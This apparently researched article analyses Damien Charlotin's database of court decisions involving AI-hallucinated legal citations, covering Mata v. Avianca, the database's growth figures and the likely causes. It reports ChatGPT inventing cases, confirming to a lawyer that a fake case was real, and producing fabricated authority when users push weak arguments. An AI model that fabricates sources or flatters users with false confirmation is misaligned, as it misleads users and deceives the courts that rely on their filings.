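# The growth of Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases in court

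## What does the database count, and where does Mata v. Avianca fit in?

AI Hallucination Cases is a free online database of court decisions in which someone relied on material that generative AI had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started it in the spring of 2025. The database held about 120 cases that May and 2,334 in November 2026, as Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), an interview for the ABA Journal. Journalists and judges cite the total, so it matters which cases Charlotin counts.

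A hallucination here is made-up content that an AI model generates as if it were real. In court papers, it is usually a court decision, a quotation or a statement of law. A fabricated citation refers to a decision that does not exist. Authority is misrepresented when the decision exists but the filing misstates what it says.

### How a language model invents a case

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. It does not look anything up unless someone connects it to a search tool. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs*, drawing on a Reuters article, say that these programs respond from patterns in large datasets and do not verify specific facts.

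Legal citations follow a very regular format, which makes them easy to imitate. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, in volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, at page 1339. In early 2023 ChatGPT attached that citation to Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, a case that does not exist, although the volume and the court do. Judge P. Kevin Castel found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that the citation belongs to J.D. v. Azar, a decision of another court. ChatGPT got the format right, but no step in the process checked whether the case existed.

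The way lawyers ask questions adds to the risk, because they usually want cases that support a conclusion they have already chosen, and that conclusion may be wrong. A study quoted by Law360 Canada found that language models often fail to correct a user's mistaken legal assumption and do not always detect their own hallucinations. The tone of the answer also gives little warning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on ABC News in March 2023 that the model would confidently present pure inventions "as if they were facts", as Shin recalled in *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court* (2023).

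Courts that reason from precedent are especially exposed to fake citations. In the United States, Britain or Australia, judges decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so much of a legal brief consists of claims about what past cases held. No judge knows more than a small fraction of those cases by name, so a plausible citation can pass until somebody tries to find it. Even a failed search proves little at first. Slaw's *Does This Case Really Exist?* describes tracing missing cases for lawyers, where the citation usually contains a mistake and sometimes the case is real but too old for any online database. Charlotin's database also has entries from Germany, France and Belgium, where courts rely less on precedent.

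Fabricated citations can also spread from one legal document to another. Westlaw, a large legal research service, now puts a warning on real decisions that mention hallucinated authority, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In an early example before Castel, the attorneys defending the lawyers who had cited "Varghese" accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, then caught and corrected the error.

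### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because it was filed after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit.

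Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had never used it before and thought it was like a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and it gave general statements but no case law. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and, as Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

The brief reached the court on 1 March 2023. Schwartz was not admitted to practise there, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew any of it. The court searched for the cases itself, could not find several of them, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

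On 25 April LoDuca filed, under oath, what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions. ChatGPT had also written the text of the fake ones. "Varghese" begins as a suit over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". LoDuca said he could not locate the ninth decision, which was cited in "Varghese".

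Schwartz admitted the source only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case and received the answer that it was.

Castel ruled on 22 June. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, a higher standard than carelessness, and he found it in both lawyers. LoDuca had sworn to papers without making any inquiry and had falsely claimed to be on vacation when he asked for more time. Schwartz had searched for "Varghese", failed to find it and said nothing. He had also described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research when it was the only source of his arguments. Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

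The judge did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the two lawyers had admitted what they did in March or April. The firm disputed the finding of bad faith and told reporters it had made an honest mistake about what the technology could do, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

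The lawyers acknowledged that ChatGPT invented six cases, while Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten, along with seven misrepresented ones. The difference is probably the four other non-existent decisions that Castel found cited in "Varghese".

### The entries before Mata

Each entry in the database is one row, normally one decision by a court or tribunal. Mata made the problem famous, but in May 2026 it was the fifth-oldest entry. The oldest was a ruling by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on 14 April 2023. By Charlotin's account, a lawyer had asked to join a case as an outside adviser and had attached a "fábula", or fable, co-written with ChatGPT. The court held that electoral proceedings do not allow such advisers, found bad faith and fined the lawyer 2,604 reais. Charlotin lists the case under fabricated submissions but records no fake precedent in it.

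Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions, decided in Western Australia on 8 May 2023, looks more like the cases that followed. The appeal court said the authorities cited by Nash, who had no lawyer, "do not exist; they are fictitious", and thought he may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The next entry is an incident in Manchester that the Law Society Gazette reported that May. Charlotin is unsure whether a formal decision exists for it. A Maine court then dismissed a complaint on 14 June, eight days before Castel's ruling.

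The order depends on decision dates. Schwartz filed his brief six weeks before the Brazilian court ruled, so the incident in Mata may well have happened before some of those listed ahead of it.

### How a decision gets into the database

Charlotin compiled these early cases after the fact. As a doctoral student at Cambridge, he had built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations, and he later taught lawyers to work with data. Robert writes that Charlotin was discussing the limits of language models in law in April 2025 when he realised how little data there was on hallucinations. He told her he wanted to be sure they "were actually an issue" and, if so, to find out to what extent.

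Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. He credits Jesse Schaefer for many American entries and a source called Courtready for many Canadian ones. Charlotin says he covers the United States better than most countries because information from its courts is easier to get. American decisions made up 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. That share reflects both the openness of American court records and the habits of American litigants, and the two can't be separated using the database.

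Anyone can download the data. Charlotin has also used it to build PelAIkan, an automated citation checker that flags hallucinated references. In June 2026 users could check three documents a month for free, according to the blog note *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He therefore has a commercial interest in the problem he measures, although each entry names a decision that others can look up.

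For a case to be included, the court or tribunal must have addressed the use of AI, "whether established or merely alleged", in more than a passing reference. It must also have "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material; an opponent's accusation is normally not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for "some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed", which he calls a judgment call.

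Many entries rest on an inference that someone used AI. In Obermann v. ICBC, a small-claims dispute in British Columbia, the tribunal could not find cases that Obermann had cited and decided that AI hallucination was the "most likely explanation". Charlotin included the case on that inference. Of the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer by October 2026, Vaquill AI found 321 with "Implied" in the field for the AI tool and 145 with "Unidentified". The inference is usually safe when a filing cites several non-existent cases. It is weaker when the only fault is a wrong quotation or a misread precedent, since lawyers made those mistakes long before ChatGPT.

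The exception lets in even weaker cases. For example, the database includes Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line, in which a federal court in Tennessee noted the defendant's allegation of non-existent citations but imposed no sanction and dismissed the suit on other grounds.

### What an entry does and does not mean

Many entries in the database concern self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer (American courts call them "pro se"). One concerns an expert witness in Darmstadt, Germany, who lost his or her whole fee. In another, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations. People often misread the database as a list of disciplined lawyers. The programmer Simon Willison's blog note, *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), described it as cases where "a lawyer was caught in the act and (usually) disciplined for it", which is wrong both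 about who is involved and about discipline being the usual result.

Many courts only issue a warning. In That Xiong v. Minga Wofford, an entry from May 2026, a lawyer cited three fabricated cases from ChatGPT, and the database lists the outcome as "No Sanctions in circumstances". Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found 116 marked with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of more than one dollar. An entry can be in both groups, and the sums include orders to pay the other side's fees.

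A single dispute can also have more than one entry. Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho has two because a federal court in New Mexico warned the plaintiff in November 2025 and again in May 2026. When the total was 912, Charlotin's list also had two rows for what looks like a single Michigan appeal of 19 December 2025, Groulx v. CSL, one naming a lawyer and the other a self-represented litigant. Mata is only one entry, although it includes ten fabricated cases.

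The largest omission is fabricated citations that no court noticed. A fabricated citation enters the database only if an opponent or judge spots it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds that decision. The database therefore leaves out most settled cases and quiet corrections. In Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, a Mississippi case from December 2025, the court identified five further cases in which the same firm or attorney admitted misusing AI. Charlotin does not claim to track all fake citations, a group he calls "necessarily wider".

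### Two ways to count

The number at the top of the database is a running total of all the entries it shows on a given day, regardless of when the courts made the decisions. A count by decision date covers only decisions from a particular quarter or year. The recording lag is the time between a decision and its appearance in the database.

Suppose the running total is 100 on 1 June, and 30 of those decisions date from January to March. On 10 June Charlotin learns of a ruling from 20 March and adds it. The running total rises to 101. The first-quarter count rises to 31, more than two months after the quarter ended, and the second-quarter count does not change. The recording lag for that ruling is 82 days.

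The lag for Mata was at least 21 months, because the database did not exist until April 2025. A jump in the running total can therefore come from old decisions as well as new ones, and the count for a recent quarter is likely to keep rising for some time after the quarter ends.

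## How fast did the count grow, and was Charlotin right that it was accelerating?

Charlotin's database had 149 entries on 8 June 2025 and 1,502 on 29 May 2026, about ten times as many in less than a year. During that time he repeatedly told reporters that cases were coming in faster. The running totals show that they were, until early April 2026. In September 2025 he also expected an exponential rise, but the total did not grow that fast.

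### Running totals up to May 2026

The database shows only its current total, so earlier totals have to come from stored copies of the page and from people who wrote the number down. Doug Austin did so most regularly on eDiscovery Today, his blog about electronic evidence in lawsuits. He put the total at 249 in *The Kitchen Sink for August 1, 2025* (2025), a weekly news roundup, and kept updating it. The figure for 10 July 2025 comes from MPR News' *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025), a story by the American broadcaster NPR.

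| Date | Running total | Entries added per day since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120 | – | Robert |
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | – | Charlotin |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | 1.8 | MPR News |
| 1 August 2025 | 249 | 2.0 | eDiscovery Today |
| 22 August 2025 | 308 | 2.8 | eDiscovery Today |
| 3 October 2025 | 424 | 2.8 | eDiscovery Today |
| 24 October 2025 | 471 | 2.2 | eDiscovery Today |
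| 14 November 2025 | 544 | 3.5 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 4.6 | eDiscovery Today |
| 30 January 2026 | 871 | 4.0 | eDiscovery Today |
| 27 February 2026 | 979 | 3.9 | eDiscovery Today |
| 3 April 2026 | 1,228 | 7.1 | eDiscovery Today |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 | 5.6 | Charlotin |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.7 | Charlotin |
| 29 May 2026 | 1,502 | 3.9 | Charlotin |

Austin's counts are consistent with the stored copies. He worked with 1,333 entries in the week of 20 April, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations are Different for eDiscovery Solutions* (2026), and reported 1,369 on 1 May in eDiscovery Today's *The Kitchen Sink for May 1, 2026* (2026). The stored copy from 25 April has 1,352 entries, which is between his two counts.

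Rates over a few days mean little, because Charlotin adds entries unevenly. The total rose by only three between 27 February and the evening of 3 March, when Austin counted 982 for eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2026). It then rose by 246 in a month. A copy of Charlotin's page stored on 30 May shows 1,522 entries, 20 more than the day before. If the table ended on 30 May, its last rate would be 5.2 entries a day instead of 3.9.

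### What Charlotin said about the pace

In July 2025 Charlotin told NPR that there had been very few cases before April and that they had since been "popping up every day". That was accurate, as his database listed 39 new cases for May and the total rose by 1.8 a day over the following month. NPR also wrongly reported that all 206 cases had occurred "only since the spring", although the entries go back to 2023.

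Charlotin went further two months later in LAist's *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications*, a story from the news organisation CalMatters. He said he had seen a few cases a month when he started tracking them and now saw a few a day, and he thought courts should expect an exponential rise. "A few a day" matches the 2.8 in the table for August and September. "A few a month" fits 2024, which had 53 known decisions by Austin's December 2025 count, better than the spring of 2025, when there was already more than one a day. The rate therefore grew less during Charlotin's own months of tracking than he made it sound.

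"It's really starting to feel a bit too much," Charlotin said in December in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He recalled adding two or three cases a day in September and said he was now adding five or six. The total rose by 146 between 14 November and 16 December, which is 4.6 per calendar day or 6.6 per weekday, so his estimate was about right.

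Charlotin made the last of these statements in early April 2026, when he told NPR that ten cases had recently come from ten different courts on a single day and that the rate was still increasing (Kaste, 2026, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*). The totals up to then show the rate rising, from 3.9 entries a day in February to 7.1 a day over the five weeks before his statement. Some days had more than ten cases. By the end of May, Charlotin had listed 22 decisions dated 31 March.

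However, he was speaking at the peak. From 3 April to 29 May the database grew by 274 entries in 56 days, or 4.9 a day. That was more than the winter rate of four a day, but well below the March rate. Charlotin may have worked through a backlog in March or received more new decisions than usual, but we can't tell which from the running totals.

### Was the growth exponential?

A count accelerates if more entries arrive per day than before. Its growth is exponential only if it rises by the same percentage in each period, so that it always takes the same time to double. A count that grows exponentially from 100 to 200 in ten weeks will reach 400 after ten more weeks and 800 after another ten.

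The doubling time over any period follows from the totals at its start and end:

doubling time = days × ln 2 ÷ ln (final total ÷ starting total)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For example, the total rose from 149 to 308 in the 75 days between 8 June and 22 August 2025. That is a ratio of 2.07, whose logarithm is 0.726, so the doubling time was 75 × 0.693 ÷ 0.726, or about 72 days. The next table shows the same calculation for four periods of roughly three months each, using totals from the first table.

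| Period | Days | Entries added | Per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June to 22 August 2025 | 75 | 159 | 2.1 | 72 days |
| 22 August to 14 November 2025 | 84 | 236 | 2.8 | 102 days |
| 14 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 105 | 435 | 4.1 | 124 days |
| 27 February to 29 May 2026 | 91 | 523 | 5.7 | 147 days |

The daily rate rose in every period, and in the last it was 2.7 times the rate in the first. The doubling time also lengthened in every period and was twice as long by the end. So the growth was accelerating, but more slowly than if the count had kept rising exponentially at its summer 2025 pace.

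If the total had kept doubling every 72 days after 22 August, the database would have had about 4,600 entries by 29 May 2026. At a constant 2.1 entries a day, it would have had about 900. The actual total was 1,502, much closer to the constant-rate figure.

Charlotin's prediction looks better when judged by the number of entries added per day than by how quickly the total doubled. A new database doubles easily because its total is small. Doubling the total took 159 entries in the summer of 2025, but would take 979 from its level in late February 2026. The daily rate, which doesn't depend on the starting total, rose by about 33%, 47% and 39% from one period to the next. That looks roughly like exponential growth, with the rate doubling about every six months. Four periods are too few to distinguish this from a rate that rises by one or two entries a day each quarter, and the last period combines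 the surge in March with the slower weeks after it. Charlotin gave no doubling time in September, and he was right if "exponential" is taken to mean only "very fast", as people often use it.

### How much of the rise came from older decisions?

If Charlotin had spent the year filling in decisions from 2023 and 2024, the acceleration would reflect his searching rather than what was happening in court.

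Because the database sorts its entries by decision date, the stored copies can be used to estimate how much of its growth came from decisions that Charlotin found late. On 5 June 2025 the database had 138 entries. The copy from 29 May 2026 had about 202 entries for decisions dated 1 June 2025 or earlier, so he must have found at least 64 of those late. These raised the count for that early period by almost half, but they made up only about 5% of the database's total growth of 1,364 entries since 5 June 2025.

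Additions of older decisions also became rarer. When the database had 979 entries, about 179 were for decisions from 25 May 2025 or earlier. Three months later, Charlotin had added 523 entries but the number of these older decisions had risen only to about 189, an increase of about ten.

Whole-year counts by decision date show the same pattern. Austin published worldwide figures in eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Two other sets, taken nine months apart, cover only the United States. The earlier is from *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small data project, and the later is from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026), an article for the Maryland State Bar Association.

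| Entries by year of decision | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 16 December 2025 | 15 | 53 | 622 (to date) | – | eDiscovery Today |
| United States, October 2025 | 9 | 34 | 299 (to date) | – | *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* |
| United States, 27 July 2026 | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 (to date) | Langham |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the database's count of American decisions rose by two for 2023 and by three for 2024. The count for 2025 rose by 225, but that includes decisions made in the last months of the year as well as earlier ones that were found late. Even after these revisions, the database has about 14 times as many American decisions from 2025 as from 2024.

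Austin used the worldwide figures to answer readers who thought people were just getting better at identifying cases. If so, he asked, why had nobody identified "a bunch of cases" from 2023 or 2024? This is a reasonable objection to the idea that Charlotin got better at searching, because a better search would also turn up old decisions. It is weaker against the idea that judges and opposing lawyers got better at checking citations, because a later search can't find fabricated citations that nobody noticed in 2024.

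Charlotin had probably missed many older cases, despite the small revisions. LAist mentions another tracker, led by Jenny Wondracek, of cases where lawyers cited non-existent authority because of AI. It had more than 600 American cases in September 2025. The two projects may well count differently, but Charlotin's database had only 342 American entries a month later, even though it also includes people without lawyers. The few late finds suggest that he did not go back for most of the cases he had missed.

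Decisions may also be added a few weeks or months late, and the yearly figures don't show how many were. The stored pages give a rough idea of when courts made the more recent decisions, because each page lists 50 in date order. Fifty decisions cover 4 to 17 November 2025, or 3.6 a day. In a copy of Charlotin's list from about mid-February, 50 decisions cover 9 to 23 January 2026, or 3.3 a day. Later copies have 50 for 31 March to 8 April (5.6 a day) and 50 for 19 to 29 May (4.5 a day).

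These samples suggest courts were issuing more such decisions in the spring than in the winter, though the evidence is thin. Without the 22 decisions of 31 March, the rate for early April falls to 3.5 a day, about the same as in November. The late-May sample is stronger evidence of a rise, because Charlotin had listed those 50 decisions within eleven days of the earliest one and was likely to find more.

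## Why did the number of recorded cases rise?

Charlotin's count can rise because people file more bad papers, meaning papers with hallucinated material in them, or because courts and Charlotin catch more of them. As a rough formula:

entries = papers drafted with AI × share filed with a hallucination in them × share caught and recorded

The count is the product of the three factors, so it would rise eightfold if each of them doubled. Charlotin's data also increased eightfold over the year to June 2026, compared with the previous twelve months, according to The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP. We can't tell from the count alone how much each factor changed, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

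### "Too good — but not perfect"

One explanation Charlotin gave Kaste is that AI is "just too good — but not perfect". He seems to mean that people stop checking a tool that is usually right. Austin gave the same explanation in eDiscovery Today and called the problem automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own checks.

A Louisiana case from May 2026 is an extreme example. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The Star reported that the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

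An experiment at Princeton University makes it possible to put rough numbers on Charlotin's idea. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) started from real filings that contained hallucinations and derived 92 prompts that could have produced them. One was a request for an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation not to waive a plaintiff's court fees. The researchers gave the prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5.1 of late 2025, each of which had been the default for free users. They then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses, counting a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page.

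The first column of figures below shows the experiment's results. The other two are calculated from those results using the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one fake among n citations if a model invents a share p of its citations. Ten citations is a realistic number, since the drafts in the experiment averaged about eleven.

| Model | Invented citations | Chance of at least one fake in a draft with ten citations | Chance of finding a fake by checking three citations |
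|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 18% |

Someone who checked three citations from GPT-3.5 would probably have discovered the problem. With GPT-4o, the same check would have found nothing 96% of the time, although about one draft in eight would still have contained a fake citation. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice errors probably cluster, so fewer drafts would contain a fake, but the pattern would be similar. The experiment did not test whether people check less when errors are rarer, so it makes Charlotin's explanation plausible without confirming it.

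The results count against the idea that cases rose because models got worse. GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, yet American entries rose about 14-fold from 2024 to 2025. GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than GPT-4o, but it came out months after the rise had begun.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to what people were filing. Its prompts came from court filings that contained errors, so they may be harder than ordinary requests. In their summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson restrict their conclusion to free and cheap models. The experiment also ended in late 2025 and did not count misrepresented authority.

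### Weak arguments and vendors' promises

Charlotin told LAist that models hallucinate more when a legal argument is hard to make, because they "try to please you". But this was as true in 2023 as in 2026, so it can help explain the rise only if more people now use AI to make weak arguments.

In Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, Hinkley said the self-represented people he sees in court had become harder to talk out of bad arguments. He speculated that chatbots were telling them the arguments were sound.

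Charlotin also suspected that companies selling AI tools to lawyers had promised too much. In 2026, for LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, he compared their current web pages with archived copies. His most striking example was a spring 2024 post by LexisNexis, one of the two big American legal research companies, titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". LexisNexis has since changed "Hallucination-Free" in the title to "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph, which repeated the claim. One lawyer quoted that paragraph to a court to explain why he had relied on the product, but he was still fined $3,500.

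Charlotin concluded that his suspicion was only partly right. Most of the main vendors had overclaimed and later backed away from their claims, but they had been more cautious than he expected. He found little sign that the legal AI company Harvey had ever made such a promise. He looked only at written marketing, and he thinks salespeople and trainers were probably more optimistic.

The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that vendors' claims caused the rise. Vendors were already toning down their claims in 2024 and early 2025, but Vaquill AI counted 14 American entries involving lawyers for 2024 and 207 for 2025. Old claims can mislead people for a long time, but most of the lawyers whose tool is known were not using a product sold to lawyers. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

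### More people drafting with AI

Wider use of generative AI is the most obvious explanation, but it is hard to measure. According to a May 2024 analysis by Stanford's RegLab, cited by LAist, three out of four lawyers planned to use generative AI in their practice. That figure covers only lawyers' intentions, not their actual use, and it leaves out people without lawyers.

The evidence on self-represented litigants is better, at least in American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% of those filed afterwards. Their share was almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

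Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group. Few prisoners can use a chatbot, but a change that affected all self-represented people should show up among them too. By fiscal 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. AI is a good candidate for the cause, though something else that affected only people outside prison could have produced the difference.

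To see whether these plaintiffs were using AI, Cohen-Sasson scored complaints in two large categories of case for signs of AI-written prose. The share of freely written complaints flagged by this score was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The flagged complaints cited far more authorities than the rest, which creates more chances for a made-up citation. Courts also dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%), which is consistent with Charlotin's point about weak arguments.

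The number of self-represented plaintiffs rose far too slowly to explain the database's growth. They filed about 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it, while the number of entries rose 14-fold. Most of the increase must come from changes in how people prepared their papers or in how many fakes the courts caught.

### Who files the bad papers?

The most detailed study of the lawyers is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn. Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's data on 9 October 2025, kept the American cases involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed three that did not belong, leaving 114. Pfefferkorn read the court orders to see which side was responsible and looked up the size of each firm.

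Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

Most American law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn did not compare the sample with the profession as a whole, so the study can't be used to estimate how much riskier small firms are. Small firms would plausibly have more trouble because they have fewer people to check a draft and often pay for less research access, as Schwartz's firm did in Mata.

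Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, who were already the majority. They were still the majority in October 2026, when Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries, or 59% of the American total. The next table combines Vaquill AI's lawyer counts for 2023 and 2024 with Langham's figures from 27 July 2026.

| Year of decision | All American entries | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers | Lawyers' share |
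|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | – | 4 | 36% |
| 2024 | 37 | – | 14 | 38% |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 | 40% |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 405 | 256 | 38% |

Lawyers' share of recorded cases hardly changed while the total grew enormously. Charlotin's American entries don't show the self-represented share rising every year. Liu and colleagues write that it has, but they merged his list with other data.

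If vendors' promises had driven the rise, lawyers' share should have gone up, because self-represented litigants rarely buy those products. A surge driven mainly by new self-represented plaintiffs should have pushed it down. These two causes could have cancelled out, leaving the share stable, but the simpler explanation is that the main cause affected both groups. Wider use of ordinary chatbots would do that, but so would greater suspicion among judges, and the stable share doesn't distinguish between them.

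### More cases caught and recorded

The California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free* shows how easily a bad brief could get past an opponent. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told CalMatters that he had written the appeal himself and then used ChatGPT to improve it. He filed the result without reading it. On 12 September 2025, the Court of Appeal fined him $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

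The court refused to award the other side attorney fees because it had not noticed the fake citations, according to a note from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The refusal gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to check citations, and more checking would add entries to the database even if filings got no worse.

The judges also chose to publish the opinion because of the fabrications, and noted that no California court had yet addressed the issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025). A court that wants to warn lawyers will write about a problem it might otherwise have ignored or handled quietly.

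Noland was also slow. LAist dates the appeal to July 2023, 26 months before the ruling. The briefs may be more recent, because 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* lists Grok among the chatbots involved, and Grok came out in November 2023. In Mata, by contrast, less than four months passed between the brief and the sanctions.

Delays between filings and rulings can make the count rise even when behaviour doesn't change. Suppose people had submitted the same number of filings with AI hallucinations every month from January 2023, and courts had taken between four and 26 months to rule on them. The number of decisions per month would have grown from May 2023 until about March 2025 and then levelled off. The real count began to rise sharply in the spring of 2025, just when the rise caused by delay would have ended, so delay can't be the main explanation.

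Publicity may have brought Charlotin more tips. He told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months, and his page asks readers to send in missing cases. The entry for Nash, the Australian case from May 2023, credits a named contributor. But few older decisions like this one were found late, so they added little to the total.

Counts from Westlaw and Lexis suggest that Charlotin's American figures don't depend much on his fame. Both research services mark decisions that discuss hallucinated authority. On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library found 645 federal decisions with a warning on Westlaw and 673 on Lexis, while Charlotin had about 720. He had many more state decisions, about 340, compared with 152 on Westlaw and 216 on Lexis. Lexis has used these warnings since June 2023, so people could already search for them before 2025.

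These comparisons cover only decisions in which a court mentioned the problem. Nobody has measured what share of fabricated citations judges and opponents caught in 2023 or catch now.

### Why didn't publicity and sanctions stop it?

When Mata became news in 2023, Willison suspected that the story would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, when Charlotin's list had passed 100 cases, Willison quoted that prediction and called it naive.

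Penalties did not seem to prevent new cases either. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", as Liu and colleagues note. The largest penalty for an American lawyer in the database is $110,204.38, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a federal case in Oregon. That total combines sanctions and costs from orders of December 2025 and March 2026. According to Vaquill AI, the court called it a coverup that someone had deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support.

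Couvrette is far from typical. Most American entries involving lawyers have no fine or costs attached, and the median sum among the rest is $3,000. Langham describes a continuing crackdown, but the figures in the article point the other way once they are set against the number of entries:

| American entries, as of 27 July 2026 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 524 | 668 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
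| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties, so the gap will probably narrow. But people who read only headlines about record fines would have overestimated the usual consequences.

More importantly, a penalty deters only people who know they are taking a risk. Mostafavi said he had not known that ChatGPT would add citations or make things up. Jenny Wondracek, who runs the other tracker, told LAist that she still regularly meets lawyers who don't know this, or who think legal AI products have solved the problem.

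Often the person who signs a court filing is not the one who used AI. 404 Media collected lawyers' explanations to courts and found that the lawyers most often blamed their assistants. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file had a paralegal draft the brief and said he had no time to review it carefully. A Florida lawyer working for free had hired an outside paralegal because he lacked experience with appeals. These are excuses from people facing punishment, but they describe ordinary ways for an unchecked draft to reach a court. For such lawyers, a rule that somebody must open every cited case would probably prevent more errors than a larger fine.

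Self-represented litigants have no law licence to lose, and most don't read the legal press. Liu and colleagues add that these litigants often lack access to the commercial databases where they could check a citation.

The rise in cases does not show that sanctions had no effect. If the number of people drafting with AI had grown 20-fold while cases grew 14-fold, the average user would have become more careful. It is also too early to judge the effect of Couvrette. Courts take months to rule on a bad filing, so most decisions from the spring of 2026 concern papers filed before the final order.

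### What the data can't separate

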